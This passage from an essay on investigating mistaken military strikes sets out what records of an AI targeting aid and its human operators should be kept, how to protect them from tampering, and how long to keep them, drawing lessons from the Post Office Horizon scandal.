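Most of these questions cannot be answered without records from the time of the decision. A log of the system's outputs, like the flight recorder Kwik suggests, is only part of what is needed. It would record the driver's score of 0.90, but not whether anyone read the warning about his phone.

To reconstruct the machine's role in the strike, an investigator needs the software version, its settings, the data it used, the date of each record and the exact output. The force should save the output rather than rely on rerunning the model. By the time of the inquiry, the force may have replaced the model and updated the database, and some language models produce different outputs from the same input.

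Establishing the staff's part in a mistaken strike requires a record of what appeared on each person's screen, which files they opened and for how long, which warnings they dismissed, and what reasons they gave. The log should also show how much time the commander had to decide and why it was short. It matters whether the commander had two minutes because a gun was about to move or because headquarters wanted a thousand targets by morning.

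The log should also include rejected recommendations, because an investigator who sees only the approved strikes cannot tell how often the analyst rejected one. If one recommendation in ten is wrong and an attentive analyst should catch 60% of those, the analyst would reject about six in every 100, even without rejecting any correct ones. The chance of approving 100 in a row would be about 0.2%, so such a run would suggest that the analyst was not really checking, or that the system was much better than its tests had indicated.

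A log may record that a file was open for ten minutes when nobody was reading it, and staff who know that the software times them may leave files open for that reason. Detailed logs of civilian phones and movements are also dangerous if an enemy steals them. Much of the material will be secret. *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence* mentions a suggestion that trusted intermediaries examine commercial software in private to protect its developers' trade secrets. Investigators with security clearance could do the same for targeting aids and publish their conclusions without the underlying intelligence.

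The unit under investigation should not have sole control of the logs. Fujitsu staff could alter Horizon branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmasters' knowledge, which made the accounts much weaker evidence than the courts assumed. A targeting system could copy each log entry to a separate office as soon as it was written, with a digital fingerprint that would reveal later changes.

The force also has to keep the records for long enough. Before Horizon, some Post Office branches used an accounting program called Capture. Lord Beamish told the March debate that when he first raised its faults, the Post Office had no information on it (Parallel Parliament). Campaigners and former users had to piece together how it worked, decades after some of them had lost their livelihoods. Survivors of a strike could not do that for a classified system they had never seen.
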